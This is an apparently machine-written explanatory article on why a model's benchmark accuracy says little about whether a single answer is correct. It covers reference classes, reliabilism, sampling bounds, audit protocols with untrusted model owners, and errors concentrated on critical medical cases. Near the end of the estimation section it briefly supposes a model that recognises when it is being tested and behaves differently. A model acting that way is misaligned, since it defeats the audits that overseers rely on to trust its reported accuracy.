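# Aggregate Accuracy and Trust in a Single Model Output

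## What an accuracy figure says about one answer

The accuracy of a machine-learning model is the share of its outputs that are correct over some collection of inputs. Developers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publish it as a percentage. A person who uses the model typically has a single output and wants to know whether it is correct. Applying the percentage to that one output raises problems that statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars were already arguing about before language models existed.

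*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Bob, a student preparing for an algebra exam. He asks a large language model a question he cannot solve, and it answers "42". He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Should he believe that 42 is correct? He could ask the model to explain its answer, but a model can give a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer or fail to give one for a right answer.

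### What the 90% measures

Stating accuracy precisely requires an input distribution μ, which gives each possible question a probability of coming up, and a ground truth, which fixes the correct answer to every question. Amit and colleagues call a model α-correct if the probability that it generates a correct answer to a question drawn from μ is at least α. That probability is the model's aggregate accuracy, and the error rate ε is one minus the accuracy. Bob's model has an accuracy of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, provided the benchmark is a fair sample of μ.

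Both the question and the model's answer are random in this definition, because the question is drawn from μ and language models usually pick their words partly at random. Let a(x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly. Accuracy is the average of a(x) over μ, and very different patterns of a(x) can have the same average. For example, suppose one model has a(x) = 0.9 on every question, while another has a(x) = 1 on nine-tenths of the questions and a(x) = 0 on the rest. Both score about 90% on a long benchmark.

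Bob can improve his odds with the first model by asking three times and taking the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, at least two of the three are right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. Asking the second model again doesn't help, because its attempts are all right or all wrong, and if it repeats a mistake, Bob may take the agreement for confirmation. A model that runs without any randomness is always of the second kind, because a(x) can then only be 0 or 1. When Bob says that such a model has "a 90% chance" of being right on his question, the 90% describes his uncertainty about whether his question is one the model gets right.

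The average limits how many questions the model can often get wrong. With ε at 0.1, the model can be wrong at least half the time on no more than a fifth of the questions, since a larger share would by itself push the error rate above 0.1. But Bob cannot tell from the average whether his question is one of them.

Statisticians call a guarantee marginal if it holds on average over the input distribution, and conditional if it holds for a given input or group of inputs, such as word problems. Bob has a marginal guarantee but wants a conditional one. He could infer one from the other if the model were equally likely to err on every question, but this is implausible because algebra questions differ so much in difficulty.

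Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, using a model that looks useless. It sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin. Suppose a user learns from an explanation of the model's behaviour that it is right much more often on some recognisable kinds of case than on others. The user now has grounds to rely on some of its outputs, even though its accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can see the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. I find this a persuasive account of what Bob lacks, though it doesn't explain how he would get it.

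### The reference-class problem

Bob could next look at how the model does on questions like his own. His algebra question may also be a word problem, a question with a whole-number answer, and a question a student could not solve, and the model's success rate will generally differ across these groups. The last group is especially relevant because Bob brings the model the questions he could not do, not a random sample from a benchmark. If models and students tend to struggle with the same things, the success rate that applies to his questions is below 90%.

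Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and it goes back at least to John Venn in 1866. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define it for a case that belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, where the outcome has a different frequency in each group. We can get both frequencies from data, but the data can't tell us which one is the probability for that case.

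The main example is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Alfred, as a spectator, has a 99% chance of not having paid. But he is also a former boy scout, and 9 of the 10 scouts present paid, so among scouts the chance is 10%. He is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, so among Canadians it is 33%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable data. Here the narrowest class is Canadian former scouts, and Alfred is the only one. Wesley Salmon proposed a stricter standard, a class that cannot be divided into parts with different frequencies. No one can check that standard with a finite amount of data, since it covers every possible division.

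Some theorists doubt that a single case has a probability. Devanesan's *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* uses the example of men with diabetes. Researchers can follow a population of these men and count the heart attacks over ten years. But Richard von Mises's theory identifies probability with frequency in a long series, so under that theory one particular man's probability of a heart attack is undefined.

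A practical response is to estimate reliability from cases close to the one at hand. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) consider a judge who must decide whether to rely on a model's prediction about one bail applicant. They point out that guarantees on average loss may not hold for a person who is poorly represented in the training data. Their method therefore checks the data around the applicant and raises a warning when there are few similar cases or when the similar cases had mixed outcomes. In their experiments, models did worse where the warnings were stronger. The method is useful, but it does not solve the reference class problem, because the analyst still has to choose which cases count as similar.

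With many predictions the position is better, and this is the new part of Roth and Tolbert's argument. Suppose two models both match the observed frequencies in every group anyone has checked, yet their predictions differ by more than ε (here a tolerance, not an error rate) on at least a share ε of people. An analyst can resolve much of the disagreement as follows:

1. Divide the people on whom the models disagree into those to whom the first model gives the higher probability and those to whom the second does. At least one of these groups contains a share ε/2 of the population.
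2. Measure the true frequency in that group. The two models' average predictions there are more than ε apart, so at least one model must be off by more than ε/2.
3. Correct that model and repeat. Each correction lowers its squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to stop.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that two models that start with a squared error of at most 0.1 can be brought within 0.05 of each other on 95% of cases in around 800 rounds, using around 34,000 data points. So two well-tested models need not keep disagreeing about large numbers of people. Alfred may still be among the other 5%, and even if the models agree about him, their shared prediction, like any other, is based on group frequencies.

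### Lotteries and buses

Even if Bob settles on a reference class and the figure is still 90%, he has to ask whether a frequency, however high, is the right kind of support for a belief about one case. Legal theorists know this question through the "proof paradoxes". In one of them, Alfred's rodeo, 99% of the spectators did not pay, yet few people think a court should find against Alfred on that basis alone.

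*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the first kind of evidence and typically refuse to rest a finding on the second, which is puzzling because the chance of a mistake is the same. Calling only the second kind statistical does not resolve the puzzle, because about thirty of every hundred buses that the witness identifies as the company's belong to someone else.

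The same contrast appears outside the law. Someone holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place. Most people would say that the holder does not know the ticket lost. A second person holds a ticket with better odds but reads a newspaper that prints different winning numbers. Given that report, the probability that the ticket won is also one in a million, yet most people would say that this holder does know. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The second holder's belief is sensitive because the newspaper would probably have printed the ticket's numbers if it had won. The first holder relies only on the odds, which would have been the same even if the ticket had won.

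Bob's evidence combines the two. The benchmark score resembles the lottery odds, since it is 90% whether or not 42 is correct. The output might resemble the newspaper, depending on how the model produced it. If the model works through the algebra, changing a coefficient in the question would change its answer in the right way, so the 42 carries information about this question in particular. But a model can also score 90% and arrive at 42 through some accidental association, in which case the 42 carries no such information.

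The weight this deserves is open to dispute. Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to sensitivity, and Enoch and colleagues assume only that something close to it matters for knowledge. They also deny that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake, and instead defend courts' suspicion of statistical evidence by pointing to how it affects incentives.

### Reliability and safety

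Under process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, high enough accuracy would justify Bob in believing a single answer from the model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a belief is justified on this view if the process that produced it yields a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Goldman did not set an exact threshold, but it is well above one half and need not be 1. If Bob believes whatever the model outputs, the share of his resulting beliefs that are true is the model's accuracy on the questions he asks.

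Even reliabilists would need more than a benchmark score to estimate that share. Vandenburgh (2023) notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that those who apply the view to computer models require a model to be reliable where people actually use it, and that its reliability there is often lower than its test score. They look for further support, such as a record of successful use or the backing of experts in the field.

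The reference-class problem also returns here in a new form. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process behind this belief is an instance of vision, of judging trees by leaf shape, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). These types differ widely in reliability, so we can't use reliabilism to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts. Conee and Feldman consider the prospects for a principled answer "worse than bleak".

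The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several reliabilist replies. Jack Lyons uses psychology to pick out the type, by specifying the algorithm at work and the conditions, such as lighting, that affect it. Erik Olsson relies on ordinary people's tendency to converge on the same mid-level descriptions. Goldman later replied that an evaluator need not specify the type at all, since someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. That seems right about the technique, but it is less help in judging her next shot if she takes it from an unusual angle.

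On the opposing view, Bob's belief may be justified, but that doesn't mean he knows the answer. Vandenburgh starts from a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, 8:14. A person who reads it has a true belief and good grounds for it, but is right by luck. Many philosophers therefore add a safety condition. A belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person would still hold it. If the person had looked at 8:15, the clock would still have shown 8:14, so the belief fails the condition.

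Vandenburgh applies this to a model that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the model learned to use differences between them, such as the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well in testing, but a healthy patient who stood differently could also have been diagnosed with Covid-19, so even a correct diagnosis may be unsafe. A model can also be highly accurate just because a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a model that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

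Whether a model's result is safe can depend on where the model is used. A detector might separate Covid patients from healthy people but mistake SARS, a related disease, for Covid. Its positive results can be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, every positive result is unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have been a SARS patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a method's global reliability, which is its record across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, which is its success in scenarios close to the one in question. A benchmark measures something like global reliability.

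A model can use an irrelevant feature and still meet the safety condition, as long as the feature never makes the output wrong. It needs to withstand only the attacks on its inputs that are likely enough in the setting where people use it. Measuring which situations are near is harder. Moving a patient a few centimetres changes the world only slightly but can change the pixels a lot, so Vandenburgh does not offer a formula for nearness. In algebra, if 42 is correct, it is correct in every possible situation, so Bob's belief passes the test trivially. A useful test has to check whether the same model would have gone wrong on slightly different questions, or on a second attempt at this one.

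The two camps disagree mainly about whether trust requires knowledge. Vandenburgh holds that it does, because a person needs to know something before they can stop inquiring and act on it. Someone willing to act on good odds can reject that premise, and for many everyday uses of a model, good odds are clearly enough.

### When a better model does worse

In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether improvement on average means improvement on each input. They trained image classifiers and saved them at successive stages of training. For each image, they plotted the probability that a classifier gets it right against the overall accuracy of classifiers at that stage. They call this curve an accuracy profile.

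The profiles fell into four rough types. Even weak classifiers got the "easy" images right, and even the best failed on the "hard" ones. On "compatible" images, the chance of success rose with overall accuracy. On "non-monotone" images, the chance of success fell over some range as overall accuracy rose. One such image showed a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Only the more accurate classifiers detected the ball, which led them away from the correct label.

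Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 such cases to show that they were more than isolated examples. They named the set CIFAR-10-Neg, after CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They started with a larger pool of similar images and used a separate, stronger model to remove those with doubtful labels. They then took the 100 images from each class on which performance had fallen most as classifiers improved. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg dropped by about 20%.

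The researchers chose these images because one type of network did badly on them, so that type's drop is partly a result of the selection. But a second type, which they had not used to select the images, showed the same drop. More importantly, pretraining, in which developers first train a model on a large general dataset, removed the effect almost completely. Today's language models all go through extensive pretraining, so we can't use the 2022 figures to estimate how often a newer model gets questions wrong that an older one got right. The figures do show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on particular, correctly labelled inputs.

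### Adopting a model and acting on an output

Bob faces two decisions that are easy to confuse. The first is which model to use for his revision, if any. He will ask hundreds of questions over a term, and if each mistake does him about the same harm, he needs the model that makes the fewest. Average accuracy on questions like his is therefore the right basis for that choice. A model that scores 90% is a better choice than one that scores 80%, even if it does worse on a few questions that he cannot identify in advance.

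The second decision is whether to write down 42. The average accuracy is a starting point for this decision, and sometimes it is enough. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can make an action rational even where they do not support knowledge, as when someone avoids the sandwiches from a deli with a poor record. If Bob has to write something and has no better candidate, he should write 42. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, he has reason to look for evidence about this specific answer.

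Amit and colleagues also describe Alice, who needs the value of a function on one input in a high-risk setting. She can use labelled examples to estimate the model's average correctness, but the estimate doesn't guarantee that the particular output she receives is correct. They propose training models to prove the correctness of each answer to a separate checking program. Bob may have a simpler check. If his question was an equation to solve, he can substitute 42 for the unknown and see whether the two sides are equal.

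## Estimating accuracy when no one can check most answers

Unlike benchmark questions, many of the questions people ask language models have no answer key. An expert may need hours to decide whether one output is right, so a developer can check only a small share of the outputs. That is often enough to estimate average accuracy. Researchers have also found ways to estimate accuracy when experts can rule out wrong answers but not confirm right ones, and when only the model's owner has the resources to check answers.

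### How many answers to check

Suppose a developer draws n outputs at random, has an expert mark each one right or wrong, and uses the share marked right as an estimate of the accuracy A. Another draw would give a slightly different estimate, and the typical size of this variation is the standard error, √(A(1−A)/n). If A is 0.9 and the expert checks 100 outputs, the standard error is 0.03, so the estimate will fall within six percentage points (two standard errors) of A about 95% of the time. If the expert checks 900 outputs, the margin shrinks to two points.

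The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so 900 random checks are about as informative for ten million answers as for fifty thousand. A more precise estimate costs more because it needs more checks. To get a margin of g at the 95% level, the developer needs 4A(1−A)/g² checks, which is never more than 1/g². At 90% accuracy, a margin of one point takes 3,600 checks and a margin of a tenth of a point takes 360,000.

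A given number of checks puts a tighter bound on the error rate when none of them finds an error. If the error rate is ε, the probability that n independent checks all come out right is (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This upper limit falls to 5% when εn is about 3, so after n checks without an error, the developer can rule out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 checks without an error give an upper bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. The 95% means that if the error rate were above 3/n, n checks would all come out right less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that any particular output is right.

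Under this rule, the number of checks needed grows with 1/g instead of 1/g², but the rule helps only if the model is nearly perfect. A model with an error rate of 0.1% gets through 300 checks without a mistake about 74% of the time. One mistake raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A model that errs on a tenth of its inputs has almost no chance of getting through a useful number of checks without a mistake.

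### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Random sampling still requires someone who can tell whether a sampled answer is right, and there may be no such person for problems that span several fields. A cardiologist may still be sure that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such judgments.

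Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and a separate expert for each option. For every question, the organisers pick an expert at random and ask whether that expert's option is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no only rules out that option. Because the organisers choose the expert at random, a no is equally likely to rule out any of the K−1 wrong options.

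Now take the questions on which the expert said no, and let q be the share of them on which the model chose the very option the expert ruled out. A correct model answer can never match that option. An incorrect one is one of the K−1 wrong options, so it matches with probability 1/(K−1). This gives q = (1−A)/(K−1), and rearranging gives the accuracy:

A = 1 − (K−1)q

With four options and q = 0.05, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. On 1,000 such questions, the experts have identified 50 wrong answers. The formula implies about 100 more errors among the other 950 answers, which leaves about 850 correct. A person who has one of those 950 answers can raise their confidence in it from 85% to about 89%, because the model avoided an option known to be wrong, but cannot tell whether it is one of the 100 errors.

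The weaker evidence gives a larger standard error. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n ordinary checks takes (1 + (K−2)/A) × n wrong-option labels. In the four-option example, that is about 3.4 times as many. The multiplier is much higher when there are many options and the model is weak. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

They tested the estimator on two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano for the mathematics questions and GPT-5-nano for the rest. The table compares estimates from 300 labels (120 for GPQA) with the accuracy on all the questions. The estimates in the last column combine the ordinary labels with K−1 times as many wrong-option labels, giving more weight to whichever kind is more precise. The ± figures show how much the estimates varied over three runs.

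| Test | Options | Accuracy on full set | Ordinary labels | Wrong-option labels | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 1.7 | 77.0 ± 12.5 | 78.0 ± 1.6 |
| MedQA-USMLE (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 92.7 ± 1.5 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 1.7 | 59.2 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 1.4 |
| MATH-MC (mathematics) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 3.9 | 48.4 ± 10.8 | 44.9 ± 3.8 |

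The wrong-option estimates are roughly right on average, but with ten options they vary by more than twelve points from run to run, so a single estimate is nearly useless at that sample size. Combining the two kinds of label slightly reduced the average distance from the full-set accuracy, from 1.9 points with ordinary labels alone to 1.4, counting a second run of the mathematics test with step-by-step reasoning.

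Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide automatic searches for better ways to prompt and combine models. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although they tried two versions of the score for each search and reported the better one.

In these experiments, the researchers used the known correct answers to generate the wrong-option labels by computer, without experts, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how well real experts would do. The method depends on choosing the option at random. If experts could name any wrong option and always picked an absurd one, the model would never match it, so q would be zero and the estimated accuracy would be 100%. If they named the most tempting wrong option, the estimate would be too low.

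Mistakes by experts matter too, because the formula multiplies them by K−1. Suppose that in the four-option example, experts wrongly reject their own option on 10% of the questions where it is correct. Of every 1,000 questions, 250 go to the expert for the correct option, who wrongly rejects it on 25. The model usually chose the correct option on those 25, and the formula counts a match each time it did, so the estimate falls from 85% to about 77%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy and biased labels that might correct for this, but have not built them in.

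### When the owner does most of the checking

The company that owns a model usually has more money and staff for evaluation than any outside auditor, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, ask how much of the work an auditor can hand to an owner it does not trust. They separately count the samples collected, meaning fresh inputs from the population of interest, and the evaluations, which involve running the model on an input and judging the output. Evaluation is often more expensive than collecting samples because it may need a human expert.

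The owner claims a certain accuracy. The auditor has to accept claims that are close enough to the truth and reject those that are too far off, and g is now the gap between "close enough" and "too far". A simple spot-checking protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor collects on the order of 1/g² fresh inputs and sends them all to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on every input, judges each output, and returns the full list of marks.
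3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of the marks is too far from the claimed accuracy.
4. The auditor picks on the order of 1/g inputs from the list at random, evaluates them independently, and rejects the claim if any mark is false.

Suppose the owner evaluates 10,000 outputs and claims 90% accuracy, but the model is right on only 88% of them. If the owner marked them honestly, the average would be 88% and the claim would fail. To reach 90%, the owner has to mark at least 200 wrong answers as right, which is 2% of the list. The probability that an auditor's 150 random spot checks miss all of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5%. This is the 3/n rule again. So few checks are enough because the auditor only needs to establish that the share of false marks is close to zero, which takes fewer checks than estimating an accuracy in the middle of the range.

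The auditor still has to collect the whole sample. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction with the owner can reduce the number of samples below the order of 1/g², unless the accuracy is close to 0 or 1. A dishonest owner can behave exactly as an honest one would if the claim were true, so the auditor can tell a true claim from a false one only through its own samples. Distinguishing two accuracies that differ by g takes about 1/g² samples.

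Artificial test questions take less work. If a public program generates the questions from random numbers that the auditor can choose, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The owner could also evaluate one public set, fixed by a lottery draw after the model is final, and any number of auditors could then check the results. However, the certificate would apply to the generated questions. If the real population differs from them by τ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the certified accuracy could be off by a further τ, which the protocol doesn't measure.

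Spot-checking in this form also assumes that the owner and the auditor would give every output the same mark. Human graders often disagree, so an honest owner would fail as soon as a spot check landed on a disputed answer. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a second protocol that tolerates some mismatches. The owner states how many answers in the sample are correct, then splits that total into a subtotal for each half. The auditor picks one half, the owner splits its subtotal the same way, and they continue until a single answer is left, which the auditor grades. At every step the owner must commit to both subtotals before learning which half the auditor will pick. The auditor repeats this process many times and rejects the claim if mismatches are too frequent.

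The mismatch rate an auditor should tolerate depends on how often the graders disagree. Suppose they give different right-or-wrong marks on at most 3% of inputs, and g is 10 points. An honest owner will produce mismatches on up to about 3% of the checks, while a false claim will produce them on at least about 7%, since genuine disagreements can offset at most 3 of the 10 points. The auditor sets the limit at 5%. Disagreement reduces the usable gap from 10 points to 4, or in general from g to g − 2κ, where κ is the average disagreement. The number of evaluations the auditor needs grows from the order of 1/g to the order of g/(g − 2κ)², which is about six times as many in this example.

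If the graders disagree on 5% of inputs, the usable gap is zero and the protocol provides no guarantee. Certifying an accuracy to within one point requires graders who disagree on fewer than one answer in 200. That seems realistic for arithmetic but not for judging whether a legal summary is misleading. The auditor also has to know a bound on the disagreement beforehand, because the protocol does not check it. The protocol certifies accuracy as judged by the owner's graders, so if they are slightly lenient, the certified figure will be slightly too high.

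These proofs concern only the average, unlike the proofs that Amit and colleagues propose for individual answers, which a later section covers.

### Two rivals and one experiment

An auditor needs to do even less checking if two well-resourced parties are competing and at least one is honest. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study this arrangement for choosing the better of two models. Their example is a researcher comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require synthesising and purifying the proteins and then imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher can run very few tests.

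In the simplest version, the researcher draws about 1/g² inputs and asks both rivals for the correct answer and both models' predictions on each one. If the two reports are identical, they must be correct, because one of the rivals is honest. If they differ, the researcher checks one disputed item to find out which rival reported falsely, and uses the other's report for everything else. The researcher then chooses the model with fewer errors on the sample. With high probability, its error rate is within g of the better model's.

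The researcher thus runs at most one experiment. With a single untrusted helper, an earlier method by Goldwasser and colleagues needs about 1/g labelled examples, which the researcher must hide from the helper to catch false reports. The rivals still have a lot of work to do, since someone has to find the correct answer for every input in the sample. They can reduce this work by looking only at inputs where the two models differ, since an input on which both give the same answer cannot help decide between them. If the researcher will also accept a model whose error rate is up to 1 + r times the better one's, the rivals need the correct answers for only about 1 + 1/r² inputs.

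The problem is harder when both models are so accurate that a random sample may contain no input on which they differ. Canetti and colleagues also have a protocol for this case, with no additive margin g. The rivals help the researcher sample directly from the inputs on which the models disagree. To stop a dishonest rival from skewing that sample, the protocol uses a procedure for verifying large sums. One rival states a total for all possible inputs and for each half of them. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the other rival points it out. They repeat this with that half until a single input remains, which the researcher checks.

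For right-or-wrong answers, the researcher ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + r times the better one's, and again looks up only one correct answer. But the rivals may have to go through every possible input. Canetti and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general if the models can be examined only by running them. Even a short prompt has far too many possible wordings to go through, so the simpler version is the relevant one for language models.

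Assuming that one rival is honest is a strong assumption, because an honest rival in these protocols must report the correct answer every time, not just be sincere. If both rivals rely on the same faulty laboratory method, their reports will agree and the researcher will never investigate. Canetti and colleagues suggest that rivals with opposed interests may be enough in practice, and note that competing parties already use a related protocol commercially to check computations. This is encouraging if the concern is deliberate lying, but competition gives less protection against mistakes that both rivals share.

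Refereed learning is also narrower than an audit. It identifies the better of two models, which is what someone like Bob needs when choosing a model for the term, but both could be poor.

### What all these estimates assume

Every method above treats the checked inputs as fresh random draws. Couteau and colleagues assume that the auditor collects the inputs after training and that the owner does not change the model during the audit. If the developer has already seen the test questions, the model may do better on them than on others like them. Repeated use of one test set causes a similar problem. Ngo and Kim (2026) review how much data is needed to avoid it in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*. To answer k questions fixed in advance from a single dataset, an analyst needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of k. If each question may depend on the answers to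 earlier ones, the best methods need a sample that grows roughly with √k. A developer who adjusts a model after each look at its test score needs this larger sample, and the standard error formula does not account for that.

The inputs must also come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. An estimate based on ordinary exam questions does not apply to Bob, who asks only the questions he could not do. In a partial remedy from Ngo and Kim, a developer trains a model with an algorithm that runs a long series of statistical queries on its data, and publishes the model along with the query answers. Any user can then check those answers against a modest sample from their own setting. If they match closely enough, the result is valid for that user, even if the developer's data came from somewhere else. Because the queries are already fixed, the sample size only has to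 grow with the logarithm of the number of queries. However, the user has to retrace the original algorithm's steps, which rules the method out for a language model that took months to train.

Finally, the model has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The mathematics assumes that a model is a fixed rule from inputs to outputs (possibly with some randomness), and a model that can recognise a test breaks this assumption, as a later section discusses. An auditor can reduce the risk by sampling from answers that users have already received. The model produced those answers before anyone chose which ones to check, so it could not have treated the checked ones differently. The sampled inputs also come from the right distribution, at least for the period the sample covers. This method doesn't help with a model that is not yet in use, and users will already have acted on any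 wrong answers the auditor finds.

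## How a low error rate can hide failures on the cases that matter

A random audit can show that a model is wrong on about 1% of its outputs, but a user still won't know which ones. A small share of the inputs often accounts for most of the possible harm. A medical chatbot, for example, mostly gets questions about colds and rashes, but occasionally gets one from a person who needs an ambulance. The inputs on which an error would be very harmful form the critical set, and δ is its share of all inputs. When δ is small, a model can do very badly on the critical set with little effect on its overall error rate.

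### The worst case

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs with an error rate ε of 1%, so 1,000 of them are wrong. If 500 of the inputs are critical, the critical fraction δ is 0.5%. The model could get all 500 critical cases wrong, along with 500 of the 99,500 ordinary ones, and still be 99% accurate.

The average does set a limit, because the errors on the critical set cannot outnumber the errors overall. If e is the error rate on the critical set, the errors there make up a share δe of all outputs, so δe is at most ε. An error rate also cannot exceed 1, which gives:

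e ≤ min(1, ε/δ)

In the example, ε/δ is 2, so the average puts no limit on e. The average limits e only when the overall error rate is smaller than the critical set's share of all cases. If ε were 0.1%, for instance, the model could be wrong on at most 20% of the critical cases. The average alone can't give a tighter limit, because a model that made all its errors on critical cases would be wrong on exactly 20% of them.

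If the model were equally likely to err on every input, only about 5 of the 500 critical outputs would be wrong. A real model might get anywhere from 5 to 500 of them wrong, depending on why it makes mistakes. Critical cases may be harder than others or rarer in the training data. A later section covers training pressures and strategies that could also concentrate errors on them.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) gives a general form of the limit on how many questions Bob's model could often get wrong. In terms of plain errors, for any δ, a model's chance of error can exceed ε/δ on at most a share δ of inputs. With ε at 1% and δ at 10%, the chance of error is at most 10% on at least nine-tenths of inputs, but the remaining tenth is twenty times the size of the critical set in the example and could easily contain every critical case.

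### Checking the critical cases directly

Suppose the operator wants the model to be wrong on no more than 25 of the 500 critical cases, or 5%. If the operator knows only the average error rate, they must allow for every error falling on a critical case. The model may then make no more than 25 errors in all 100,000 outputs, an ε of 0.025%. By the 3/n rule, establishing this takes about 12,000 random checks without an error.

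If the operator can identify the critical cases and sample from them, about 60 checks without an error are enough. Random sampling takes 1/δ, or 200, times as many, because 12,000 random outputs contain only about 60 critical ones. The other 11,940 checks provide no information about the critical set, and a single error among them would invalidate the result even if it were harmless.

Direct sampling requires a way to find the critical cases. Hospital records, for example, may show which past patients had emergencies. Without such records, a reviewer would have to look through about 12,000 inputs to find 60 critical ones, although deciding whether a case is critical may take much less work than judging the answer. An automatic filter could speed this up, but the measured error rate would then apply only to the cases the filter catches. For example, the filter might catch 400 of the 500 critical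 cases. If the model is wrong on 5% of those 400 and on all 100 that the filter misses, its error rate on the full critical set is 24%.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) checked critical cases in this way in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using case descriptions written by clinicians. Each description had 16 variants, which differed in details such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms. For 480 of the responses, physicians had agreed on a single correct level of urgency.

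| Correct advice | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

The system sent half of the emergency patients to a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. This failure is hard to detect from its overall accuracy, which was about 66% and would rise only to 69% if the emergencies were left out. Adding test results and vital signs to the descriptions raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. In the emergencies, the system recommended too little urgency in 18 of 32 responses with this information and in 15 of 32 without it. That difference is too small to show that the extra information made the emergency recommendations worse, but they did not visibly improve despite the large gain in overall accuracy.

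The 48.4% figure itself averages different kinds of cases. The 64 emergency responses came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the system made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would lower the error rate on emergencies from 52% to 17% and make the asthma failures harder to see. The test also required the system to choose one of four levels, and OpenAI may have changed the system since, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current users get bad advice. They are better evidence that errors can be concentrated in cases where mistakes do serious harm.

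### Weighting errors by cost

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. In the triage test, telling someone with a mild sore throat to see a doctor lowered the score as much as telling someone close to respiratory failure to wait a day or two. A developer can instead rate how harmful each error is and compare models by their expected harm per output.

In the running example, suppose an ordinary error causes 1 unit of harm and a critical error causes 1,000. Model A is the worst case above, with 500 critical and 500 ordinary errors, so it causes 500,500 units of harm. Model B is wrong on 2% of both kinds of case, so it makes 10 critical and 1,990 ordinary errors and causes 11,990 units. Model B makes twice as many errors as model A but causes less than a fortieth of the harm.

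The expected cost per output has two parts:

expected cost = ε × (average cost of an error) + covariance of cost and error

The average harm here is the harm an error would do, averaged over all inputs, including those the model gets right. The covariance is positive if the model errs more often where errors do more harm. It is zero for model B and accounts for almost all of the harm from model A's errors. The error rate therefore ranks models correctly if all errors do about the same harm, or if each model errs equally often where errors do little harm and where they do a lot. It can mislead when some errors do more harm than others and the models err on different inputs.

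*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduces a medical benchmark that accounts for the severity of errors. It uses 100 real cases in which a physician asked a specialist for written advice, and a panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. Across 24 AI systems, the share of cases in which following the advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing in every case. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A reviewer who checks only the statements in an answer would therefore find nothing wrong with many of these outputs.

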